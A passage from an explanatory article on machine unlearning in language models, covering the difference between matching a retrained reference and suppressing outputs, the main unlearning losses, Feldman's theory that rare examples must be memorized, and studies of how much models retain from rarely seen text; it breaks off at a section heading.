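# Why rare hazardous facts may be harder to unlearn than common knowledge

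## What unlearning a fact means, and what counts as rare

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for making a trained model lose particular knowledge, or the influence of particular training data, with less computation than retraining it from scratch. Interest in it began with privacy. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), policymakers and engineers started to treat it around 2016 as a way to honor the European "right to be forgotten" after a person's data had already been used to train a model. Researchers have since proposed the same tools for copyright disputes and for safety, where the hope is to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system.

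Some facts appear thousands of times in a model's training data and others only once, so the same unlearning procedure may not work equally well on both. Experiments have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers mean different things by "unlearning", "rare" and "harder".

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training runs the model over a huge collection of documents and, at each position, adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. This lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is near zero when the model gives the right token almost all the probability, and it grows as that probability falls. The model's ability to state a fact is a by-product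 of many such adjustments, so, as Bogen and colleagues stress, no one can find the fact in the weights and delete it like a row from a database.

A harmless example of a very common fact is that Paris is the capital of France, which is stated in thousands of documents and can be inferred from many more. For a very rare fact, suppose that the needle clamp of a discontinued sewing machine needs a tightening torque of 1.7 newton-meters, and that this figure appears in one scanned service manual and nowhere else in the training data.

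### Two goals under one name

The stricter use of the word starts from data. A developer picks a *forget set*, the training examples whose influence should go, and everything else is the *retain set*. The standard of success is the *retrained reference*, a model trained from scratch, by the same procedure, on the retain set alone. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the formal version. Call the full training data $D$, the forget set $F$, and the retain set $R = D \setminus F$. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the documents, so it produces a distribution over possible models. Exact unlearning means that the unlearned model $\Theta'$ has the same distribution as the retrained one, $\Theta_R$. Approximate unlearning allows some distance between the two distributions, up to a tolerance. One popular choice of distance, borrowed from differential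 privacy, requires that for every set $S$ of possible models

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same with the two models swapped. Setting $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to zero gives back the exact version.

Building the reference for a frontier model usually costs too much, so Yoon and colleagues accept stand-ins, such as a smaller model that researchers can afford to retrain, or a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the forget set.

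Suppose the forget set is a single encyclopedia article about Paris. The retrained reference still names Paris as the capital of France, because thousands of other documents state that fact, so a correctly unlearned model should name it too. If the forget set is instead the sewing-machine manual, the reference can only guess at the torque, and an unlearned model that still gives 1.7 has failed. Under this standard, the right response to a forget question depends on what else is in the training data.

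Safety researchers, however, usually want the model to be unable to supply the information at all. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes the ideal as a model that cannot show the unwanted behavior even under attacks designed to extract knowledge, in unfamiliar situations such as a foreign language, or after a small amount of further training. This standard does not compare the model with a retrained reference. If the aim were to make a model unable to name the capital of France, a model that answered "Paris" would fail even if it matched its reference perfectly.

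Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing data from a model and suppressing content in its outputs, and they argue that neither guarantees the other. Suppression can leave the information in the weights, and a model can still be able to produce the content after the data is removed. For example, the image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licenses, with no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse among them. It can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse, which they attribute to people's own photographs, such as those taken at Disney World.

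A developer could try to bring the goals closer together by enlarging the forget set until the reference model no longer had the fact. To remove the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the developer would have to delete every sentence that states it, and then the articles on embassies, French elections and the presidential palace from which a reader could work it out. The model would also lose everything else in those articles. Bogen and colleagues describe the same problem in general terms, writing that a narrow forget set misses material that carries the information, while a broad one removes much that nobody meant to target.

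The two goals barely conflict for the torque. Without the manual, the reference could answer only by a lucky guess or by inference from the manuals of similar machines, so matching the reference is nearly the same as being unable to answer. The more often a fact appears, the more the two goals differ. A study's choice of goal can therefore strongly affect whether rare facts or common ones seem difficult to unlearn.

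Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for matching the reference and to call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. They have a point, because papers sometimes claim deletion but show only that the model stopped answering. But the wider use is well established, and they concede that adding a qualifier before "unlearning" would be enough, provided the evidence supports the claim.

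### How the main methods work

All the common unlearning methods continue training the model with a changed loss. The probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $P_\theta(y \mid x)$.

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training. It minimizes

$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in F}\,[\log P_\theta(y \mid x)],$$

the average log-probability of the answers in the forget set, so that each step makes those answers less likely. The trouble is that a logarithm has no floor. Cutting the probability of "Paris" by a factor of a thousand lowers the loss by about 6.9, and cutting it by another thousand lowers it by 6.9 again, long after the answer has stopped appearing. The weights keep moving and other abilities go with them. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence of the Facts*, print an example of what an overdone unlearning run looks like: asked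 for the capital of France, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model replied "LaBaguette".

*Gradient difference* trains the model to unlearn some examples while it continues ordinary training on others. Its loss is $L_{GA} + \lambda L_{R}$, where $L_{R}$ is the ordinary training loss on the retain set and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term. A similar method replaces $L_{R}$ with a penalty for diverging from the original model's output probabilities on the retain set.

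*Negative preference optimization*, or NPO, deals with the missing floor directly. Let $r$ be the probability of the unwanted answer divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in F}\,[\log(1 + r^{\beta})],$$

with $\beta$ a constant. At the start $r$ is 1 and, for $\beta = 1$, the loss is about 1.39. When the answer has become a hundred times less likely, the loss is about 0.02, and all further reductions together can gain only that last 0.02. The push fades as the answer disappears. A variant called SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer instead.

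Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced *representation misdirection for unlearning*, or RMU, which works inside the model. Between input and output a model computes long lists of numbers, its hidden activations. RMU trains the activations at a chosen layer, $h_\theta(x)$, toward a fixed random direction whenever the text comes from the forget set, and holds them near their original values $h_{ref}(x)$ on the retain set:

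$$L_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\,\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\,\|h_\theta(x) - h_{ref}(x)\|^2.$$

The vector $u$ is random and has length one, $c$ sets the strength of the push, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the anchor. Later layers then receive something close to noise when the text concerns the forbidden subject.

*Refusal training* is the simplest of the five. The developer pairs each forget question with a fixed reply such as "I don't know" and trains the model on those pairs with the usual loss, $-\log P_\theta(\text{"I don't know"} \mid x)$. This loss doesn't cover cases where the fact might come up outside a question.

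Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort these methods by whether they are meant to remove knowledge (the gradient-ascent family and NPO) or suppress it (RMU and refusal training). They also report reasons to doubt that the first group removes it. In one experiment they describe, a model unlearned by gradient ascent answered the full question incorrectly but answered a fragment of it correctly. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression because both act on the likelihood of particular outputs. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, cite an analysis that traces much of RMU's effect to noise that the model injects when it detects a harmful context, so the underlying knowledge may still be there.

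None of these losses contains a term for how often a fact appeared in training. The sentence about Paris and the sentence about the needle clamp each count as one item in the forget set, and the method applies the same rule to both.

### Senses of "rare"

In the plainest sense, a fact is rare if it appears few times in the training text. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) measures this by counting how often a subject and its answer appear within 200 tokens of each other in Dolma, the public text collection used to train the open model OLMo-7B. France and Paris appear together 18,399,078 times. The count is approximate because a passage can mention both without saying that Paris is the capital of France. "Rare" is also relative in this study. The least frequent third of its capitals has a median count of 4,897, and the low-count group of its books and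 authors has a median of 124. Both counts are far higher than would be expected for a figure that appears in only one manual.

Researchers who cannot search the training data often treat a fact as rare if its subject is unpopular. Borisiuk and colleagues score each fact by the average monthly Wikipedia page views of its subject, so the capital of France and the most obscure statistic about France get the same score. A subject's popularity can also differ sharply from how often a fact about it appears in the data. Shakespeare's *Othello* is a very famous play, yet its full title, *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*, appears near its author's name only 128 times in Dolma, compared with 209,420 times for *Twilight* and Stephenie Meyer. The count is low partly because most people write the short title. Frequency counts can therefore mislead too, because they count specific strings, and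 a model can learn one fact from many different strings.

An example may also be rare in the sense of being *unlike its neighbors*. The fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia is common by any count, but it breaks the pattern that most countries' capitals are also their largest cities. A learner that relied on this pattern would name Sydney.

The last sense is a *high memorization score*, which measures how much more likely a model is to predict an example correctly when that example was in its training data. If a single document mentions a village in rural France and says its official language is French, that statement occurs only once, but its score is near zero because a model trained without it would still get the answer right. The torque would score high if the model learned it, but near zero if the model trained on the manual once and retained nothing, because the answer would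 then be wrong with or without the manual. Each sentence about Canberra scores low despite being atypical, because the model could learn the same fact from thousands of others.

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, found a related separation in image classifiers, between how heavily an image is memorized and how much its internal representation mixes with those of other images. They sorted training images by memorization score and examined the trained network's representations of them. Forget sets with low, medium and high scores were all heavily mixed in with the retain set, even though heavily memorized images are often odd or mislabeled and might be expected to sit apart.

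### Senses of "harder"

Rare facts may be harder to unlearn because a model cannot work out an arbitrary detail from anything else. If it has the detail at all, it must have stored it as a separate item, and methods that weaken general patterns may leave such items intact. There is also reason to expect the opposite. Thousands of documents have reinforced a common fact in many wordings, so it ought to be harder to remove than a single stored item. Krishnan and colleagues begin from this second idea, expecting a model's "belief" in frequent facts to be stronger. Barez and colleagues lean the same way, calling the removal of specific training examples relatively straightforward and the removal of knowledge spread over many documents more complex.

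These arguments can talk past each other, because "harder" has at least four meanings.

| "Harder" means | What the hypothesis then predicts | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|
| A larger gap to the retrained reference | Unlearning leaves the model further from its reference on rare facts than on common ones | Zhao and colleagues, sorting images by memorization score |
| An answer that persists | The model goes on giving rare answers under treatment that stops it giving common ones | Krishnan and colleagues, by frequency; Borisiuk and colleagues, by popularity |
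| More collateral damage | Removing rare facts costs more of the knowledge that was meant to stay | Borisiuk and colleagues, including facts that share a subject or an answer with the forget set |
| Easier recovery | Rare facts come back after less retraining, or under weaker attacks | None of these three; Barez and colleagues list it among the requirements for unlearning |

The studies therefore test different hypotheses, which can't be assumed to be true or false together. Suppose a model refuses both example questions. Both refusals count as successes if the test is whether the answer persists. Compared with the retrained reference, however, the refusal is close to right for the torque but badly wrong for the capital, because the reference still answers that question correctly if other documents about Paris remain in the retain set. Doing worse than the reference on the forget set is called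 overforgetting, and only a study with a reference can detect it.

Unlearning also has to change the model's behavior more for highly memorized examples. Zhao and colleagues point out that if an example has a low memorization score, the original model and the retrained reference already behave alike on it, so doing nothing nearly succeeds. For a highly memorized example, the two models start far apart. This difference follows from the definition of the score, but whether a given algorithm can close it has to be tested experimentally.

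Recovery tests also need a comparison. If a few steps of retraining on unrelated text bring back "Paris", the model may have reconstructed the answer from its remaining information about France. Yoon and colleagues therefore recommend giving the retrained reference the same extra training and checking whether the fact returns faster in the unlearned model. Recovery of the torque figure is clearer evidence. If 1.7 returns reliably and the retraining text neither contained nor implied it, the figure was still in the weights after unlearning.

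### Hazardous facts and average scores

Broadly, a hazardous fact is information that would materially help someone cause serious harm, for instance with a chemical or biological weapon or a cyberattack. Much of this knowledge is dual-use. The same chemistry or description of a software flaw also serves researchers and defenders, which is why collateral damage from unlearning matters so much here.

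Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, meaning a specific fact or pattern, from capability, which comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, often from several fields. Each piece may be harmless alone. Their main worry is that a model can rebuild a capability from what remains after the dangerous parts are removed. On that view, common knowledge matters a great deal, and the danger isn't confined to obscure details.

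Rare details are still particularly important. If a harmful project needs ten pieces of information and nine of them are in any university library, a model adds little unless it supplies the tenth. Whether that detail remains in the model after unlearning may matter more than how the model does on everything else, and an average score is a poor way to measure it.

Suppose evaluators ask a model 1,000 open-ended questions after unlearning, 990 on textbook material and 10 on details that appear in only a handful of documents. The model fails all 990 and answers all 10 correctly. Its score of 1 percent suggests nearly complete forgetting, but someone who owns the textbook could look up everything the model forgot and still get the ten rare details from the model.

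## The theory that rare examples have to be memorized

A developer can remove a rare detail only if the model stored it. Modern neural networks fit odd examples as well as common patterns, even though the textbook view is that a good learning algorithm ignores details that appear only once, because fitting every odd example makes a model more complex without making it better on new data. Feldman (2019) notes in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that these networks typically get 95 to 100 percent of their training examples right, often on tasks where they get only 50 to 80 percent of new examples right. They can even fit over 90 percent of a large image collection after researchers have replaced every label with a random one, which is possible only by memorizing.

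Feldman argues that an algorithm often has to memorize rare examples to be as accurate as possible on new data. It also memorizes useless examples, because nothing in the training data distinguishes them from the useful ones.

### Feldman's model

The theory concerns classification, in which an algorithm is given $n$ labeled examples and then predicts the labels of new ones. Feldman treats the data as a mixture of *subpopulations*, groups of similar examples that share a label. For example, pictures of birds differ by species, viewpoint and setting, so herons photographed from below might form one subpopulation. A subpopulation need not match a category that people would name.

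The frequencies of the subpopulations are long-tailed, meaning that a few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a substantial share of the data. In the Zipf distribution, the standard example, the second most common item is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. At most, the algorithm has a prior, which is a list of the frequencies that occur but doesn't show which frequency belongs to which subpopulation. Formally, Feldman draws each subpopulation's frequency at random from the list and rescales the results so they add up to one.

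The theory also assumes that the learning algorithm can't predict a subpopulation's label well before it has seen a member, and that once it has fitted one member, it tends to give the same label to the others. Feldman calls this second property coupling.

A large dataset drawn from such a mixture will contain *singletons*, examples that are the only members of their subpopulation in the training set. Write $\text{err}(A)$ for the expected error of algorithm $A$ on new data, $\text{opt}$ for the lowest error that any algorithm could achieve, and $K$ for the number of singletons that the trained model still gets wrong. With perfect coupling and correct labels, Feldman proves that

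$$\text{err}(A) \ge \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[K], \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance that this subpopulation supplies exactly one of the $n$ training examples is $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, because one example has to come from it and the other $n-1$ have to come from elsewhere. The denominator of $\tau_1$ is the average of that chance, without the factor $n$, which cancels. The numerator is the same average with an extra factor of $\alpha$ in each term. So $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once.

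A mistake on a singleton adds that expected frequency to the model's error rate. If the model has the wrong label for the only heron seen from below in its training data, it will mislabel all such herons in future, and they make up a share $\alpha$ of future data. When coupling is imperfect or some labels are wrong, the added error shrinks in proportion but doesn't disappear.

The full theorem has similar terms for subpopulations that appear twice, three times and so on. A mistake on one of these adds more to the error than a mistake on a subpopulation that appears once, since repeated appearances suggest a higher frequency. But the algorithm doesn't need to memorize any single member, because it can learn the label from the others.

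Feldman computes how much failing to fit rare examples increases a model's error, using a Zipf distribution with 50,000 subpopulations and $n = 50{,}000$ training examples. About 17 percent of the examples are singletons, and each one that the model fails to fit adds at least $0.47/n$ to its error. With ten equally common classes, an algorithm that fits the singletons poorly does about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible algorithm, whose error is about 15 percent.

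### Why an algorithm can't skip the useless examples

Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 training examples are singletons. If each of their subpopulations has a true frequency near 1/10,000, together they make up about 20 percent of future data, and getting them all wrong lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Guessing between two equally likely labels reduces the loss to about 10 points. If each subpopulation instead has a frequency near 1/100,000,000, getting them all wrong lowers accuracy by about 0.002 points.

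Feldman calls subpopulations with a frequency around $1/n$ *atypical* and much rarer ones *outliers*. Memorizing atypical examples makes a model more accurate on new data, but memorizing outliers has almost no benefit. The training set looks the same in both cases, though, with 2,000 examples that are each unlike any other. Any particular outlier is very unlikely to appear, but if tens of millions are possible, thousands of them will.

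Feldman considers a mixed prior in which half of all data comes from subpopulations of frequency $1/n$ and half from subpopulations of frequency $1/n^2$. With 10,000 training examples, there are about 1,840 singletons from atypical subpopulations and 5,000 from outliers, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.27/n$. An algorithm that knew the true frequencies could ignore the 5,000 outliers and lose only 0.005 points. Without that knowledge, an algorithm has to treat all 6,840 singletons alike. It would lose up to 18 points by ignoring them all, so the best policy is to memorize them all.

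The torque figure in the sewing-machine manual is probably an outlier in this sense, since almost no future text will require it. The theory gives a reason a model might store it anyway.

Rarity alone doesn't produce this result. Feldman proves that if every subpopulation is either much more common than $1/n$ or rarer than about $1/(2n^2)$, an algorithm can skip all the singletons and lose at most $1/n$ in total, even if singletons are numerous. So the case for memorization depends on whether real data has many subpopulations with frequencies near $1/n$, which is an empirical question.

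### The memorization score

So far the theorem is about fitting examples, meaning getting them right after training on them. To connect fitting with memorizing, Feldman introduced the memorization score. For training example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, in a training set $S$, the formula is

$$\text{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i) = y_i].$$

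Here $h$ is a model that algorithm $A$ produces, and $S \setminus i$ is the training set without example $i$.

In a task with ten equally likely labels, a model trained without a singleton has a 10 percent chance of guessing its label, and a model that fits it is right every time, so the singleton's score is 0.9. If the rest of the data gives no clue to an example's label, any model that fits the example will have a high score on it. Feldman also shows that the average score over a training set equals the gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones, apart from a negligible correction. A network that gets 100 percent of its training examples right and 75 percent of new ones therefore has an average score of about 0.25.

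### Tests on images and text

Computing the score directly would mean retraining many times without each example in turn, which for 50,000 images comes to millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated it with less computation. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large standard collection of labeled photographs, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images in 100 classes. Each network trained on a random 70 percent of the images, so any given image was included for about 70 percent of the networks and left out for the rest. An image's estimated score is the share of networks trained with it that label it correctly, minus the share of networks trained without it that do. The method needs only thousands of training runs because every network contributes to the estimate for every image.

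About 32 percent of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more. When Feldman and Zhang removed these images and trained again, accuracy on test images fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen images lowered it by about 2.6 points. The memorized images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average ones, even though many of them looked ambiguous or mislabeled. The difference of 0.8 points is modest, but the random set also contains about a third of the memorized images, which tends to narrow the gap.

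More specifically, the theory predicts that each memorized example should help mainly with a few similar test examples. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs in which a memorized training image raised the model's chance of labeling a test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 of its 10,000 test images. Of those 888, 774 depended on a single training image. Retraining without the training images in these pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.06 to 73.52 percent. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14 to 45.38 percent, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall.

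This is better evidence for the theory than the ImageNet comparison, because the loss occurred almost entirely where the theory predicts. Some of the loss reflects flaws in the collection, since the most strongly linked pairs were almost always near-duplicates or pictures from the same series. But more than 80 percent of the pairs had a weaker link, and those pictures usually looked alike without coming from the same series.

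Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on text, training a small pretrained language model, DistilBERT, on three classification tasks. One task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Removing the 30 percent of sentences with the highest memorization scores lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30 percent. The highest-scoring sentences tended to mix praise with criticism. Among negative sentences, 35.8 percent of the phrases in the most memorized tenth were positive, compared with 23.2 percent overall.

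In another task, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another. One heavily memorized example depended on knowing that an iPod is an MP3 player, and the two terms appeared together only once in the training data. This is close to memorizing a rare fact, although the model only had to choose a label, not state the fact.

Zheng and Jiang estimated the scores from a single trained model using an influence function, a mathematical approximation that avoids retraining. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) warn in *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning* that such approximations often agree poorly with actual retraining in deep networks. However, the removal results don't depend on exact scores, because Zheng and Jiang retrained after removing the examples.

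Researchers still dispute what the score measures. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares it with how accurately a network predicts labels that have no connection to the images, and finds no correlation between the two measures on CIFAR-100. The paper objects that Feldman's score directly measures generalization. The objection has some merit. Networks fit nearly all their training examples, so the first term of the score is usually close to 1, and the score varies with whether the other examples are enough to predict the label. It doesn't measure how much information about an example the network holds. But it does measure whether the other examples are enough, which is what matters for deletion. The published scores also remain a standard reference, and *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026)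 uses them to check a new measure.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that the theory groups valid but unusual examples with errors, although the two call for different treatment. A lobster half hidden by its background should stay in the training set, but a crab labeled "lobster" should be removed. Someone who can inspect the pictures can follow this advice, but an algorithm that has seen only one example of a kind cannot, and Feldman's result depends on that inability.

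### Storing more than the label

A label may carry only a few bits of information, while a page of a manual contains thousands. Brown, Bun and colleagues proved that in some tasks an accurate model has to store most of the information in a training example as well as its label (*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, 2020).

In one of their tasks, each example is a string of $d$ bits. Every subpopulation fixes the values of a small set of positions and leaves the others to chance, and the model has to recognize which subpopulation a new string belongs to. With many examples from a subpopulation, an algorithm could see which positions never change and discard the rest. With one example, every position looks equally important, so the algorithm has to keep nearly all of them. Brown and colleagues show that any algorithm with close to the lowest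 possible error satisfies

$$I(X; M \mid P) = \Omega(nd),$$

where $X$ is the training set, $M$ the model and $P$ the true distribution of the data. The left side is the amount that the model reveals about this particular training set to someone who already knows $P$. The right side means that this amount grows at least in proportion to $nd$, the total number of bits in the training set. Much of what the model stores is therefore irrelevant to its task.

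The proof assumes that subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for natural language or images. The bound also doesn't show that anyone could extract the stored data efficiently, although simple attacks did recover singletons from small networks trained on artificial data.

Li, Luo and colleagues question whether such results carry over to subpopulations with more than one example. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, answer this for simple cases. They measure *excess* memorization, the information a model holds about its training examples beyond what it has learned about the distribution they came from. For a subpopulation with $k$ training examples, the required excess memorization falls roughly as $d/k$ if its members scatter around a center in a bell-shaped cloud,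 and roughly as $d/4^k$ in the bit-string task. Going from one example to five therefore cuts the requirement about fivefold for the cloud and about 256-fold for the bit strings.

In this theory, there is no sharp boundary between rare and common examples. With each additional example, the model has to keep less information about the individual ones. How quickly that amount falls depends on how easily the algorithm can separate the shared pattern from accidental detail.

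### From memorization to deletion

Zhao and colleagues point out that unlearning has to change a model's behavior more for highly memorized examples, and the formula gives the size of that change. If the forget set contains only example $i$, the second term of the score describes the retrained reference, so the score is the gap that a correct deletion has to close. For the singleton with a score of 0.9, deletion has to take the model from certainty to a one-in-ten guess. For one copy of a common pattern, the gap is near zero.

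The score for a single example can mislead when there are copies. Suppose that the training data contains two scans of the sewing-machine manual. Removing either scan changes nothing, because the other still gives the torque, so each has a score near zero. Removing both leaves the reference guessing. Usynin and colleagues describe this insensitivity to duplicates as a general feature of leaving out one example at a time. For a forget set $F$ that contains several examples, the relevant quantity for a question $x$ with answer $y$ is

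$$\Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x) = y] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S \setminus F)}[h(x) = y].$$

A developer who wants to predict how a deletion will change the model must therefore find the copies and paraphrases first. A low score may mean that a fact is common, or only that it appears twice.

Deleting examples can also make the remaining ones rarer. If a subpopulation has two members and a developer removes one, the other becomes a singleton. This may help explain the privacy onion effect. As Li, Luo and colleagues describe it, removing the training examples most exposed to privacy attacks exposes others that were previously safe.

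Forgetting a single rare example should lower accuracy very little. In Feldman's Zipf example, the expected loss is $0.47/50{,}000$, or about 0.001 percentage points. The loss becomes serious only when a developer prevents memorization in general. Differential privacy does this during training by limiting how much any one training example can affect the model. In one comparison that Feldman cites, it lowered accuracy on a set of house-number photographs from 92.8 to 82.7 percent. Forgetting might lower accuracy somewhat more than the formula suggests if a model also uses rare examples in combination, as *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues.

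### A distinct trace need not be hard to erase

The score measures how much the answers of two finished models differ. It doesn't measure how difficult it is to turn one model into the other by adjusting weights, so the theory doesn't show that memorized examples are harder to unlearn.

A fact learned from one example might well be easier to isolate. Few other answers depend on the torque of one needle clamp, so a method that weakens that association might do little other damage. The CIFAR-100 removal test is consistent with this. When Feldman and Zhang removed the influential memorized images, nearly all the harm fell on closely related test images. But they removed the images by retraining, so their result describes the ideal outcome of unlearning and doesn't show that a method that uses less compute can reach it.

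Another of their experiments suggests that the trace may be hard to locate. To save computing time, they retrained only the last layer of a trained CIFAR-100 network on random subsets of the images, keeping the rest fixed. If the last layer did the memorizing, the scores should have been similar. But only 38 training images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already learned to represent the odd images much like ordinary members of their class. A method that edits only the last layer would therefore probably miss most of what the network has memorized. This result only concerns where one kind of image classifier memorizes, and does not show how many steps of gradient ascent would undo the memorization.

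### Labels, facts and limited capacity

The theory's theorems don't directly cover hazardous facts in language models. They concern labels from a fixed set, whereas a language model states facts in free text, with many possible wordings and often an unlimited range of answers. Feldman and colleagues argue that a language model is also a classifier, because it chooses the next token from a fixed vocabulary, and that it represents passages with similar meanings by similar internal values, so passages form clusters much like subpopulations. The theory therefore plausibly carries over to language models, but the proven bounds apply to idealized clusters and not to real text.

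The closest results for facts use singletons, the facts that appear exactly once in the training data, for a different purpose. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model can't work out from patterns. Both use Alan Turing's estimate that the share of observations that appear exactly once is roughly the probability that the next observation will be new. If 2,000 of 10,000 training facts are singletons, about 20 percent of the facts that come up later will be new to the model. The papers use this to derive a minimum rate at which certain models will state falsehoods. Their results are about facts missing from the training data, so they don't establish that a model memorizes the facts it saw once.

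The theorems also describe what an algorithm must do to come close to the lowest possible error, but they don't show that any particular model comes close. The bound of Brown and colleagues requires a near-optimal model to store a fixed fraction of all $nd$ bits, so the model must be at least that large. A smaller model has to leave out some of the singletons, which makes it less accurate. Large language models are usually much smaller than the text they train on, and developers often show them each document only once or a few times. The theory doesn't determine which rare facts such a model will keep.

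## What language models retain from text they see rarely

Researchers have to measure whether a language model keeps a particular rare fact, and the cleanest way is to insert text into the training data a known number of times and then test the finished model. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (*Hubble*, 2025) did this with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (weights), trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English web text. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each, and held back a random group of texts for comparison.

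In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, inserting test questions into the training data once was enough to raise accuracy on three tests, including PopQA, which asks for short facts. So a model can retain something from text that appears once. But these were favorable conditions, because Wei and colleagues tested the models on the same questions they had inserted. When the researchers inserted paraphrases of questions from another test, the models failed to answer the originals.

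The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could reproduce almost all the details of biographies that appeared 16 times, as long as the prompt contained the rest of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the person's name. The model also retained some kinds of detail better than others, even within the same document.

Wei and colleagues also found that, given the same number of copies, the model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized text less strongly than the one trained on 100 billion. The number of times a fact appears therefore means little without the size of the training set, since ten appearances could make a fact fairly prominent in a small collection but obscure in a large one.

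### Word-for-word recall

An earlier study, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), measured recall of text that already occurred in the training data. It tested the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection. The researchers gave a model the start of a passage and counted the passage as extractable if the most likely continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. To see how repetition affected recall, they sampled 1,000 passages at each of many levels of duplication, from a couple of copies to about 900.

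The models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times. Each doubling of the number of copies added about the same number of percentage points to the share of passages that could be extracted, and a tenfold increase in model size added 19 points. A model can complete some passages, such as a run of consecutive numbers, without having memorized them, so Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of the recall came from memory.

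The largest model also completed more passages when the prompt was longer, 33 percent with 50 tokens of context and 65 percent with 450. These rates are high because the sample contains far more duplicated text than the Pile does, but the increase shows that a short prompt can miss much of what a model has stored.

Reproducing a text exactly is also much harder than knowing a fact from it. A model could give the sewing-machine torque without being able to recite the page of the manual. In one of Wei and colleagues' comparisons, the model's loss was measurably lower on Wikipedia passages inserted four times than on passages it had never seen, but word-for-word recall showed no difference until 16 copies.

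### Answering questions about rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested facts more directly. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000.

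The counts overstate how often the training data gives the answer. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions, and only 33 percent of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. If that share holds for rare facts, only three or four out of ten matching documents give the answer, which makes 25 percent accuracy fairly impressive.

Two comparisons indicate that language models had trouble with questions about obscure subjects because they failed to recall the facts, not because the questions were harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest matching documents. Language models showed the same pattern when the prompt included a paragraph containing the answer.

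Kandpal and colleagues then tested whether the matching documents caused the accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted every document that matched any of 100 questions from each frequency band, and trained again. This removed about 30 percent of the training data. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents. It hardly changed on questions with few, because the original model had rarely answered them correctly.

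The second model is in effect a retrained reference for a forget set containing every matching document. For the average rare question, the original model was already close to that reference, so deletion could change little. This seems to conflict with the theory that rare examples have to be memorized, which predicts a large gap between the two models.

### How much a model can store

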